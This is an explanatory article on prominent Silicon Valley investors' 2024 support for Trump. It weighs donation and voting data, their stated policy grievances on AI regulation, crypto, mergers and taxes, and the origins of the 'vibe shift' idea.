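# Silicon Valley's 2024 turn to Trump, the "vibe shift" and American AI policy

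## Who in Silicon Valley moved toward Trump in 2024, and how large was the shift?

During the 2024 US presidential campaign, several of Silicon Valley's best-known investors and founders endorsed Donald Trump and spent large sums supporting him, though their industry had favored Democrats for decades. The most prominent were Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and David Sacks. They gave policy reasons, above all the Biden administration's treatment of AI and cryptocurrency. Meanwhile, a claim spread online that there had been a broader "vibe shift" since about 2023, in which the culture moved away from progressive norms and right-leaning views became safe to voice. After Trump won, Sacks became the White House "czar" for AI and crypto, and federal AI policy changed direction.

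The records show that very few people shifted a very large amount of money toward Trump, although press coverage in the summer of 2024 often described the whole region as changing sides.

### The region and the people

Most of Silicon Valley lies in Santa Clara County, south of San Francisco. Hillary Clinton beat Trump there by 52 points in 2016, according to the returns compiled in akashic's *Santa Clara County, California*. Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that its writer spent that election night talking to the industry's politically connected people and found it almost impossible to locate a Trump supporter.

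Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the data-analysis company Palantir, was the exception. He gave $1.25 million during the 2016 campaign and spoke at the Republican convention, and many of his peers scorned him for it, as CBS News' *Silicon shift?* recounts. By 2024 Thiel had soured on Trump and announced he would not donate to any candidate.

Most of the people who took his place are venture capitalists. They raise money from pension funds, university endowments and rich families to buy stakes in young companies. Most of those companies fail, and the profit comes from the few that go public or sell themselves to a larger firm, so rules on mergers, share offerings and capital gains matter a great deal to the business. Andreessen and Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms, which had $43 billion under management in 2024, according to The New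 York Review of Books.

None of the four had publicly backed Trump in 2016 or 2020, but their political histories differed. Andreessen, who made his name with the Netscape web browser, supported the Republican Mitt Romney in 2012 and Clinton in 2016. Sacks, an early PayPal executive who runs the firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts the podcast *All-In*, also supported Romney, then gave $70,000 to Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Jacobin's *Tech Turncoats* (2024). After the January 6 attack on the Capitol, he said that Trump should be disqualified from office (Von Drehle, *What's Driving Support for Trump Among Some Silicon Valley Elites*, 2024). Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, has said that he voted for Clinton and then for Biden. His earlier donations were modest and went to both parties, according to Reader Supported News' *How Tech Billionaires Became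 the GOP’s New Donor Class*.

Of the four, Horowitz comes closest to being a straightforward convert. He and Andreessen both called themselves long-time Democrats when they endorsed Trump, but the description fits Andreessen less well because he had backed Mitt Romney in 2012.

### The campaign, June to November 2024

On June 6, Sacks and his fellow podcaster Chamath Palihapitiya hosted Trump at Sacks's house in San Francisco, where about 80 guests paid up to $300,000 each. The event is usually said to have raised $12 million, a figure that Harmeet Dhillon, a Republican official acting for the campaign, gave to reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, more support for Trump is trickling in*. Palihapitiya had said in 2016 that he would "absolutely" throw someone off his board for donating to Trump. Trump wasn't the hosts' first choice in 2024 either, as they had already held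 fundraisers for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Vivek Ramaswamy.

Biden faltered in his debate against Trump on June 27. On July 13 a gunman wounded Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him on X within the hour. Two days later Trump chose JD Vance as his running mate. Vance had worked at one of Thiel's investment firms. Thiel had put $15 million into Vance's 2022 Senate race, and Sacks had given $1 million. Thiel, Sacks and Musk had all lobbied Trump to pick Vance.

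Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump on their own podcast on July 16. They said they made the choice on behalf of "little tech", their name for startups as opposed to the big incumbents. Fortune (2024) quoted Horowitz predicting that many of his friends would be "pissed off" with him for speaking well of Trump.

Biden left the race on July 21 and endorsed Kamala Harris, who had known many of the Valley's executives since her years as San Francisco's district attorney. Hundreds of venture capitalists publicly supported her (Parvini and O'Brien, 2024, *VCs backing Kamala Harris*), and more than 700 signed a pledge called "VCs for Kamala". In October Horowitz, one of the four best-known names on the Trump side, told his staff that he and his wife would also make a significant donation to groups supporting Harris, whom he described as a friend.

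In July, Musk denied reports that he would give $45 million a month (MacLellan, 2024, *Silicon Valley is divided over the election*), but by the autumn he was giving about that much in two weeks.

### Dollars

Musk gave $43.6 million to his own super PAC, America PAC, in the first half of October alone (Fortune, 2024). A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on an election but may not give to candidates. His total for the election cycle was more than $290 million, about $250 million of it to America PAC, according to year-end Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings reported in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election* by Wright and Leeds-Matthews. More than $50 million went toward cash giveaways tied to a petition.

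Musk gave more than any other donor in the country. OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan group that tallies FEC filings, put him at $291.5 million and the banking heir Timothy Mellon second at $197 million, according to Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. Only two of the ten were solidly Democratic, and one of them, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was also a technology figure.

A count made a few weeks earlier gave a different result. *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted* (Brice and Rapp, 2024) added up four years of individual gifts by the Valley's big names, using FEC data as of September 20. Moskovitz and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman led, with more than $55 million each to Democrats. Thiel, Andreessen and Horowitz came next.

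A made-up case shows the arithmetic behind that reversal. Suppose 10,000 people in an industry give $2,000 each, and 8,000 of them give to Democrats. Democrats receive $16 million and Republicans $4 million, so the Democratic share is 80% of both dollars and donors. If one more donor then gives $290 million to Republicans, the Democratic share of dollars drops to about 5%, while the Democratic share of donors only drops to 79.99%. Anyone who used the share of dollars to measure opinion in the industry would wrongly conclude that nearly all the Democratic donors had switched sides.

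The money still matters. A campaign can spend $290 million from one man as easily as the same sum from a million people, and it knows who gave it. The shift also extended beyond Musk. According to a *Washington Post* analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans, quoted by FlowingData (2025), many of the richest people in technology swung toward Republicans.

### Donors

Donations from the wider industry were very different from Musk's. By late May 2024, people in the communications and electronics sector, which includes the technology companies, had given $18.1 million to Biden and the groups supporting him and $1.4 million to Trump and his, according to OpenSecrets figures published by the Los Angeles Times. All Republicans together had received 22% of the sector's $25.8 million in presidential donations, which implies that Trump's Republican rivals had received about three times as much as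 he had.

For the full cycle, the *Wall Street Journal* put the Democratic share of the sector's donations at about 80%, with a similar ratio at Google and Microsoft, in a passage that Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) reproduces. That figure probably leaves out most of Musk's $290 million. The *Journal*'s name for the sector suggests that it used OpenSecrets data, and the method note on OpenSecrets' *Interest Groups* page explains that its party percentages cover only gifts to candidates and parties, which the law caps, and exclude super PAC money. If so, the 80% is a better guide to how the industry's ordinary donors lean than to its total spending.

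Venture capitalists are a better test, since the story was mostly about them. Pirate Wires (2024), a newsletter with close ties to Thiel's circle and no obvious wish to play down the shift, counted donations by the Valley's most influential venture capitalists. By June 19, eight days before the debate, they had given $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans. Republican receipts had "cratered" since 2021–2022. But the same count has Democrats ahead in only seven of the past eleven years, and by just 20% in total. Top investors were never as Democratic as the engineers, so a Republican faction among them was less new than the headlines suggested.

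These figures are all sums of money. The only real count of donors comes from the Los Angeles Times, which matched FEC records for the Valley's main cities. About 3% of the people there who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the following cycle. Many residents of those cities don't work in technology, and the count stops before the July endorsements. The final share may therefore be higher, but it would have to be many times higher to amount to a realignment.

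### Votes

Sacks's answer to figures like these was that there was "a lot of preference falsification going on in Silicon Valley," meaning that people favored Trump but were afraid to admit it. That could partly explain the donation records, which are public and list the donor's name and employer. But it doesn't apply to votes, which are secret. If there were thousands of quiet supporters, they should have shown up in the November results.

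Santa Clara County voted 68% to 28% for Harris. That was a swing of 8 points to Trump since 2020, and Riccardi (2025), in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right*, described it as matching the shift across California. The final counts are slightly less kind to the idea of a tech revolt:

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic votes, Santa Clara County | 511,684 | 617,967 | 510,744 |
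| Trump votes, Santa Clara County | 144,826 | 214,612 | 210,924 |
| Democratic lead, county (points) | 52.1 | 47.4 | 39.9 |
| Democratic lead, California (points) | | 29.2 | 20.1 |

The county moved 7.5 points toward Trump and the state moved 9. Business Insider, using provisional counts in November, had presented the swing in three Bay Area counties as proof that Silicon Valley was turning to Trump. But a shift specific to technology should appear as an extra swing on top of the state's, and the county swung less than the state. Whatever moved farmers in the Central Valley and warehouse workers east of Los Angeles presumably moved people in Palo Alto as well.

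Trump also received about 3,700 fewer votes in the county than in 2020, but his share rose because the Democratic vote fell by about 107,000. Five counties around the bay together cast 389,000 fewer Democratic votes than in 2020, according to Rogue Valley Times' *In Kamala Harris’ home county, 1 in 5 Biden voters disappeared* (2024). One San Franciscan who stayed home, a member of a group protesting the war in Gaza, told the paper that his community was disillusioned with Harris and her party. Trump had gained about 70,000 votes in Santa Clara County between 2016 and 2020.

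County returns rule out a mass shift to Trump but not a modest one. They give only net totals, so some Biden voters may have switched to Trump while some of his earlier voters stayed home or moved away. Most voters in the county also don't work in technology. If a fifth of them did, and that fifth had swung 5 points further than their neighbors, the county's result would have moved by only one extra point, which ordinary local variation could easily hide. The returns also can't show whether a few dozen rich men moved toward Trump.

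### Executives and employees

Elon Musk's employees at X, Tesla and SpaceX gave overwhelmingly to Democrats in the 2024 cycle while he campaigned for Trump, according to Jones (2024) in *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*. In 2020, employee giving had favored Democrats by seven to one at SpaceX and nine to one at Tesla. Employees of Meta, Alphabet and Apple also mostly backed Democrats in 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*, although the heads of all three companies attended Trump's inauguration.

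Even technology executives, who used to donate fairly uniformly, have split into a left-wing and a right-wing camp, according to work by the Columbia law professor Reilly Steel that Jones cites. People with access to those circles told Semafor's reporter that a surprising number of mid-level vice presidents, rich from stock options and unknown to the public, had drifted away from the Democrats over four years. That may well be right, but it is hearsay, and the donation totals show little sign of it. Lenny Siegel, a liberal activist and former mayor of Mountain View, told Riccardi that the shift amounted to "a handful of people who've gotten the attention."

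### What founders believed in 2017

The best evidence on the politics of technology founders predates the 2024 election. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and wrote to 4,245 of them in February 2017. They received 691 replies (16%) and analyzed those from US citizens and residents. Most respondents were millionaires. For comparison, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public in the same week. They had registered their predictions in advance.

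Of the founders, 75.2% had supported Clinton and 8.8% Trump. They answered most questions like Democratic donors, with 96% supporting same-sex marriage, 82% universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and 83% higher taxes on people earning over $1 million a year. Only 23.5% liked the idea of a government that does nothing beyond defense and policing, compared with 68.4% of Republican donors, which contradicts the popular image of the libertarian founder.

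The exception was regulation, on which the founders were more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors on a combined scale. About 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to lose influence, compared with only 18% of Democratic donors. Self-interest didn't seem to explain all of this, since Broockman and colleagues found many of the same views among Stanford computer science students who hadn't yet founded anything, but not among biology students.

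The survey covers founders and chief executives in general, few of them as rich as Musk, and it doesn't show what the same people thought seven years later. But even when founders were voting for Clinton by more than eight to one, they disliked regulation about as much as Republican donors did, so that dislike alone can't explain why some moved toward Trump in 2024.

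## Why did they say they moved, and do the reasons hold up?

Andreessen and Horowitz made their case in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), eleven days before they endorsed Trump. They call bad government policy the biggest threat to startups and promise to judge politicians on that issue alone, regardless of party.

### The Little Tech Agenda

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that America was the leading power of the twentieth century because its technology, economy and military strengthened one another, and that startups have always led in technology. But startups must compete with incumbents that have more money and better-known brands. Incumbents can also lobby for rules that only they can afford to follow, which is called regulatory capture. Andreessen and Horowitz see signs of it in the slow productivity growth of recent decades, and they conclude that a government hostile to startups weakens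 the whole country.

The step about productivity is shaky. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, points out that venture capitalists grew very rich during those same slow decades and only started to worry about productivity when their own investments were at risk. Capture does happen, though, and a company with ten employees feels the cost of a compliance lawyer more than Microsoft does. The six specific complaints are easier to check:

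- Regulators use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble the blockchain industry.
- Regulators are getting the go-ahead to do the same to AI.
- Regulators press banks to cut off startups and founders they dislike.
- Regulators stop big companies from buying startups.
- Defense and intelligence agencies favor big incumbents more than ever when they buy technology.
- The government wants to tax unrealized capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that their owner hasn't sold.

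Andreessen and Horowitz also want looser regulation in health care, education and housing. They ask for factories built around automation and AI, weapons from new companies, more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, and a government-wide effort to help American technology companies abroad.

Trump's record is a poor match for the request on immigration. In his first term, his appointees consistently made it harder for skilled foreigners to come and work, as the economics writer Noah Smith notes in Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right*. In June 2024, on the podcast Sacks co-hosts, Trump promised green cards to foreign graduates of American colleges, but his campaign soon narrowed the offer.

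When Horowitz and Andreessen endorsed Trump in the podcast episode *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), they relied on three of the complaints, those about taxes, AI and crypto, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen read out the Republican platform's pledge to repeal the Biden AI order and said they had "confirmed all this" with Trump ten days earlier, over a three-hour dinner at Trump's golf club in New Jersey (Techdirt, *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, 2026).

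### The Biden AI order

Most of the order, which Biden signed in October 2023, told federal agencies to write guidelines, carry out studies and set up task forces, as Ben Tarnoff explains in The New York Review of Books. It imposed only one firm duty on private companies. Using the Defense Production Act, a Truman-era law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, their protections against theft and their safety test results, but they didn't need permission to train or release anything.

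The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, so reaching 10^26 takes roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, which very few startups could spend on one training run.

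No developer announced a model above the threshold in 2024, and outside estimates don't clearly put any of that year's releases above it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which is 38% of the threshold. By most estimates the first model to pass it was Grok 3, released in February 2025 by Musk's company xAI, in which a16z is an investor. Companies also had to report training runs they were planning, so some may have filed reports before they had anything to release.

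The complaint is weak as a description of what the order required in July 2024, but it makes more sense as a prediction. The Commerce Department could change the threshold without going to Congress, and computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies. Andreessen also thought he had seen this happen with crypto, which started with unclear rules and ended with lawsuits. He told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in January 2025 that the government was "ramping up a similar campaign" against AI. Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing* reproduces a long passage of that interview.

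### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 went further than the Biden AI order. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with versions of them modified at a cost of more than $10 million. Developers had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If a developer broke these rules and harm followed or was imminent, the state attorney general could sue. Penalties could reach 10% of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

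Smith overstated the bill in July by writing that it would impose criminal penalties on the people running AI companies if their models caused large-scale harm. The version then before the legislature made it perjury to lie to the state about safety, and legislators removed even that provision in August.

Startups had a better objection, which was that the bill could hurt them even though it never mentioned them. Many of them build on models that Meta and others release for free, and Meta might stop releasing its models if it could be sued over what strangers did with them.

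Even so, SB 1047 is a poor reason for preferring Trump to Biden. It was a state bill, and Democrats were divided over it. Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote it, Nancy Pelosi and others opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Musk probably didn't endorse Trump out of fear of AI regulation, since he said six weeks later, in August, that California should probably pass the bill.

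### Crypto and the banks

The complaints about crypto are better supported. Gary Gensler, whom Biden appointed to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), held that most digital currencies are securities, like shares, and that the companies trading them must follow securities law. In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange and one of a16z's best-known investments, for operating without registration. The SEC had allowed Coinbase to go public only two years earlier. Coinbase had also asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for digital assets, and the SEC refused.

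The courts were divided over the SEC's treatment of crypto. A judge let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead in March 2024. But in 2023 another judge had ruled that some sales of the currency XRP weren't securities sales, and an appeals court had called the SEC's refusal of a Bitcoin fund "arbitrary and capricious". Those rulings gave the industry grounds for calling the rules unclear. Gensler still had reason to enforce them, since the exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing.

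Andreessen describes this in much stronger terms. He told Douthat that the government ran a "terror campaign" and issued Wells notices, which he called "basically a public announcement" of a coming lawsuit. A Wells notice is actually a private letter in which SEC staff warn a company that they plan to recommend charges and invite it to reply, although companies often publish the letters themselves.

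He also said that the government "debanked an entire generation of founders" and their families, meaning that it got banks to close their accounts. Documents support part of this claim. Letters that Coinbase obtained through a public-records lawsuit show that in 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, asked about two dozen banks to pause or hold off on crypto business. But the letters are about banks' own crypto products and services, and they don't show officials ordering banks to close the personal accounts of founders or their relatives. A bank under that pressure might well drop a crypto founder to be safe, and it often wouldn't tell him why, so it's hard to establish how many founders lost accounts this way.

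The Republican platform, as quoted in The New York Review of Books, promised to end the "unlawful and unAmerican Crypto crackdown", and Trump vowed to fire Gensler. For an investor with a lot of money in crypto, these promises were probably the most solid policy reason given.

### Mergers and defense contracts

Big companies were buying fewer startups. Technology mergers had fallen to a multiyear low by 2024, which Tarnoff partly blames on Biden's antitrust enforcement. He also notes that Meta and Alphabet were cutting costs and were less interested in deals. Adobe dropped its $20 billion purchase of the design company Figma, another a16z investment, in December 2023, but mainly because it saw no way to get approval from British and European regulators.

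The complaint is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which the same big companies are trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". Tarnoff calls this a contradiction "rooted in contradictory interests" and doesn't think it is quite hypocrisy. Trump wasn't certain to fix the problem either, because Vance had praised Lina Khan, the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the person most identified with the policy.

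The claim that the government favored defense incumbents "more than ever" is hard to reconcile with events in 2023 and 2024. According to figures Tarnoff cites, a record 356 aerospace and defense companies raised a total of $7.17 billion in venture capital in 2023. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril, a weapons startup in which a16z has invested, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for the next stage of its program to build drones that fly alongside fighter jets.

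### The tax on unsold shares

Biden's budget for fiscal 2025 proposed a minimum tax of 25% on the income of households worth more than $100 million, counting unrealized gains as income. Andreessen called the proposal "the final straw", and he and Horowitz wrote that it would "absolutely kill" both startups and venture capital.

In its explanation of the budget, the Treasury proposed to phase the tax in between $100 million and $200 million of wealth, by capping the bill at half of the taxpayer's wealth above $100 million. A founder might own $150 million in unsold, publicly traded shares that cost her almost nothing, and have no other wealth or income. A 25% tax on her gain would be $37.5 million, but the cap would reduce her bill to $25 million. She could pay the first year's bill over nine years, at about $2.8 million a year, and the payments would count toward the tax due when she eventually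 sold.

If her company were still private, she could owe nothing until she sold. The Treasury would treat taxpayers as illiquid if less than 20% of their wealth was in assets that trade on a market, and they could then choose to leave their other assets out of the calculation. When she sold, she would pay the usual capital gains tax plus a deferral charge of at most 10% of the gain, or $15 million.

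That's a lot of money, but the tax wouldn't force the founder of a private startup to sell shares to pay tax on paper profits. A founder worth $90 million wouldn't owe it. The people with the most to fear already had large fortunes in public shares, which describes successful investors better than startup founders. Tarnoff also saw "no chance" that Congress would pass the tax.

### The May 2024 meeting

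After the election, Andreessen gave a more dramatic reason. He told the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, that meetings with Biden officials about AI had alarmed him. They told him "flat out", he said, "don't fund AI startups."

He gave Douthat a longer version a few weeks later. He and Horowitz went to Washington in May 2024 and met "very senior people in the White House," who said that AI would be "a function of two or three large companies" under direct government control. "There will be no start-ups," he quoted them as saying. When the two investors asked how anyone could ban open-source AI, which is only math and code on the internet, an official supposedly replied that the government had classified entire areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same again. González's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*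 quotes the end of the story, in which the two men decide in the West Wing parking lot, "Yep, we're for Trump."

Andreessen gave no names, and there is no published record of the conversation, so the best check is what he and Horowitz said at the time. On the July podcast, two months after the meeting, Horowitz complained that the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models." That is a forecast about the cost of AI, which many people in the industry shared in 2024. In the January 2025 account, it had become a plan to shut everyone else out. *The Little Tech Agenda*, also from July, doesn't mention such a plan either, although it would have been by far the best evidence for its argument.

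Perhaps the two men held the story back because they still had to deal with the administration. It seems more likely that officials predicted a concentrated industry and said they would regulate the few companies in it, and that Andreessen took this as a threat. The remark about physics could easily be real. Biden's AI adviser Ben Buchanan compared AI to nuclear weapons and the space program in The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), and noted that the government had less control over AI because it hadn't paid for it.

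Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would presumably have run one of the two or three chosen companies. When Weiss asked him about Andreessen's account, he said, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said OpenAI had met with the administration and other companies, but nobody had proposed anything like that. Altman wasn't in Andreessen's meeting and had an obvious interest in denying a deal. But he wasn't protecting Biden's staff, whom he described as not competent enough to arrange one.

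The administration's public policies also suggested the opposite, that it wanted competition in AI. In January 2024 Lael Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, held a meeting on how to keep the AI industry open to new companies. According to the summary the White House published, participants worried about concentration in chips, computing power and data, and discussed how open-source models might affect competition. Biden's AI order also directed agencies to promote competition. In July 2024, after a study required by the order, the Commerce Department advised against restricting open models for the time being.

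But the guest list for Brainard's meeting may explain some of the bad feeling. The outside participants came mostly from universities and from advocacy groups that want tougher antitrust enforcement. The only company was Yelp, and there were no venture capitalists.

Sacks has since endorsed Andreessen's account. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he replied "True" to a clip of it in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, and added that Biden's AI staff had gone on to work for Anthropic. Their jobs in 2025 are not evidence of what they said in May 2024.

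### Other explanations

Smith, writing days after the endorsements, listed seven things pushing the technology industry to the right. Three were economic: taxes and regulation, antitrust, and crypto. The others were years of hostile press coverage, diversity programs and employee activism, lingering bitterness over "cancel culture", and the unease of some Jewish and Asian people in the industry about antisemitism, crime and progressive ideas on race. He also suspected that some businessmen simply wanted to be on the winning side, since Trump was then the favorite. But nearly everyone in the industry lived with these pressures and most stayed Democrats, as Smith stressed, so his list explains why people were annoyed better than it explains which of them moved to the right.

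Tarnoff looks for the explanation in venture capitalists' finances. When interest rates were near zero, investors gave them record sums, $128.3 billion in 2021 and $173 billion in 2022. Rates rose, and fundraising fell by 60% in 2023. Few startups were going public or being bought, so the funds couldn't pay their investors back. Taxes and regulators that had seemed tolerable in the boom now looked like a threat. This explains the timing well, and Smith makes a similar point, but it explains the choice of Trump less well. Hundreds of venture capitalists went through the same bad years and supported Harris, while a16z, whose founders backed Trump, raised $7.2 billion in April 2024 and suffered less than most.

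Karpf thinks all of this is too generous. In his view, a16z supports whatever politics raise the value of its investments. It owns crypto companies, so it wants crypto left alone, and it opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with its startups. By July 2024 the firm had put nearly $50 million into political committees, most of it into Fairshake, the crypto industry's main committee.

His theory did well in its first test. On November 1, 2024, four days before the election, a16z and Microsoft published a joint statement on AI policy. In *AI for Startups*, Horowitz, Microsoft president Brad Smith and colleagues (2024) write that "Little Tech and Big Tech can work successfully together." They want regulation only where its benefits outweigh its costs, and they want copyright law to let AI systems learn from published work. Both requests would help Microsoft at least as much as any startup.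 Andreessen also sits on the board of Meta. In the firm's defense, Microsoft endorsed protecting open-source AI and letting startups choose their own models, which are real startup causes. But the statement doesn't mention mergers or antitrust, where the two sides' interests differ most.

Self-interest doesn't rule out sincerity. Even the students in Broockman and colleagues' study disliked regulation, and Andreessen may believe what he says and also profit from it.

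Mike Masnick argues in the Techdirt article that the investors wanted access to power. Much of the July podcast was about who would meet them. Horowitz said they had "attempted and failed" to see Biden, and had asked Gensler for a meeting at least half a dozen times. Trump hosted them for dinner, and his daughter Ivanka brought her children to Horowitz's house. By June 2026, when Masnick wrote, Trump's officials had begun reviving the kind of government review of new AI models they once mocked, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes. The investors stayed loyal to Trump anyway, and Masnick took that as proof that policy had never mattered to them.

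Horowitz later donated to groups supporting Harris, a friend, which fits this theory. Other facts fit less well. By their own account, the pair had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, which is more access than most firms get. People who want to change a policy also care about meeting the person who can change it. Gensler was suing companies they owned, so his refusal to see them was a policy grievance as well as a personal one.

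Musk's personal grievance is easier to see. In August 2021, Biden left him out of a White House event for electric-car makers, reportedly because Tesla's workers had no union, although Tesla was the leading American manufacturer. For long stretches Biden wouldn't mention Tesla when he promoted electric cars. In 2022, Musk called him "a damp sock puppet in human form." Musk visited the White House once during Biden's term, in September 2023, to talk to aides about AI, and didn't see the president (Fabian, 2024, *Elon Musk has only visited the White House once during Biden’s term*).

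Juleanna Glover, a former adviser to Musk, dates the trouble to before Biden was elected. In *Can Democrats afford to take on Big Tech?* (2026), she says she spent the summer of 2020 texting Musk's number to people in Biden's campaign and asking for someone to call him, but they ignored her. Musk says he still voted for Biden that November, so being ignored can't on its own explain his move to Trump.

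## What was the "vibe shift", and what does it explain?

Many of Trump's supporters in technology described their turn to him as part of something bigger than a policy dispute. They called it a "vibe shift" and said that people could now say things that would recently have gotten them fired. The phrase originally referred to changes in fashion.

### From fashion to politics

The trend forecaster Sean Monahan introduced the term "vibe shift" in his newsletter *8Ball* on June 9, 2021, according to *The forgotten history of the vibe shift* (Weaver, 2025). He meant the moment when a dominant style starts to feel dated. His signs of a new shift included low-rise jeans and flash photography at parties. In Blackbird Spyplane's *The internet doesn't have to be miserable*, the critic Dean Kissick dates the online chatter slightly earlier, to June 1–5, which he jokingly calls "the official dates".

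The phrase reached a much larger audience on February 16, 2022, when Allison P. Davis wrote about Monahan in *New York* magazine's The Cut. Politics was a small part of the article. Monahan told her that people were losing interest in the culture war, and he later traced the change to a New Right scene in downtown Manhattan.

Santiago Pliego, who worked at the venture fund of New Founding, a conservative investment firm, turned the phrase into a political slogan with an essay in early 2024. *The Vibe Shift Goes Global* (Ferguson, 2024) dates the essay to February, and a March 13 podcast episode, *Vibe Shift* (American Reformer, 2024), introduced it as new and viral.

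Pliego's *Vibe Shift* begins with James Damore, an engineer whom Google fired in 2017 over an internal memo in which he argued that something other than sexism might explain why more men than women work in technology. Pliego thinks that by 2024 Damore could have posted the same argument on X to a friendly audience of tens of millions. He defines the vibe shift as "the speaking of previously unspeakable truths" and as a return to "Reality". Those are separate claims, since a view can become safe to voice without being true.

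He also thinks that Musk's purchase of Twitter "accelerated (and perhaps directly caused)" the change, because people who spoke out could previously be banned from the main public forum. The dates fit acceleration better than direct cause. Musk took over in October 2022, before the period of at least six months, starting around August 2023, in which Pliego says he noticed something surprising every day. But Monahan had noticed people tiring of the culture war well before Musk owned the site.

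The most original part of the essay, which never mentions Trump, is about coalitions. Pliego lists AI accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, alongside Bitcoin holders, gun owners, Christians and "normal families". He also praises a group of young founders in El Segundo, California, who are openly religious and patriotic and build things like rainmaking machines. In his view, bureaucrats, activists and credentialed experts press all these people to "conform, stagnate, decelerate". He calls them "co-belligerents", who need to agree only on whom they are fighting.

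Tyler Cowen, an economist with many readers in Silicon Valley, connected the idea to the election. In mid-July, days after the attempt on Trump's life, he posted "The changes in vibes — why did they happen?" on his blog, Marginal Revolution (2024). He gave 19 reasons why a defeated president with a felony conviction had become the favorite, including inflation, disorder at the border, men leaving a party they found too feminine, and Trump's humor and skill with social media. He thought Democrats had lost few votes by attacking Big Tech, but a lot of "money and social capital".

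Three weeks later, as Harris rose in the polls, Noah Smith asked in Noahpinion's *The Democrats' new sunny vibes* for a new list of reasons why the vibes had shifted again. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Have the vibes shifted back?* (2024) that they hadn't. He took Harris's cheerful, policy-light campaign as a sign that Democrats had noticed the shift. A surge for Trump or Harris isn't much of a test of the theory if either one would confirm it.

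After Trump won, the columnist Ezra Klein called Cowen's post one of the most prescient of the election, in a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Ezra Klein on the vibe shift* (2025). On December 12, 2024, the historian Niall Ferguson extended the phrase to foreign policy, using it to mean escalation instead of de-escalation. He wrote that it had only "clicked" for him once it was "imported to the world of tech", and he credited Pliego. By February 2025, Sam Altman was crediting Trump with a vibe shift in Silicon Valley (Nolan, *Sam Altman credits Trump for ‘vibe shift’ in Silicon Valley*, 2025). *The vibe shift is here* (Litman, 2026) uses the phrase for the shared joy of a Moon mission, a Knicks championship and the World Cup.

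### Who spread the idea

Most of the people in technology who promoted the vibe shift also had money or status at stake. Musk controlled X, and a16z had committed $400 million to his purchase of it. Mike Solana, who founded the newsletter Pirate Wires in 2020, also worked for Founders Fund, Thiel's venture capital firm. Sacks and Palihapitiya started the podcast *All-In* with two other investors during the 2020 lockdowns.

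In *We Are the Media Now* (Solana 2024), Solana openly asked technology executives to buy subscriptions and stop giving scoops to reporters who hated them. "Are you enjoying tech's vibe shift?" he wrote. "It didn't just happen." He had raised money for Pirate Wires about 18 months earlier from investors he didn't name. But he was also more skeptical of the shift than most. He pointed out that venture capitalists' donations had barely changed and wondered whether people were "just talking more openly on X".

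Many of the ideas were older than Pliego's essay. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he argued that free markets and technology can solve nearly every material problem, so slowing them down does harm. He wrote that if faster AI development would have prevented a death, preventing that AI from existing "is a form of murder". George Packer quotes the passage in The Atlantic's *The Venture-Capital Populist* (2026).

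Andreessen's argument includes the deaths that delay would cause but not any that it would prevent. A year's delay might postpone a cancer drug, but it might also give developers time to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon. His argument works only if delay would cause more deaths than it prevents, and accelerationists and their critics disagree about whether it would.

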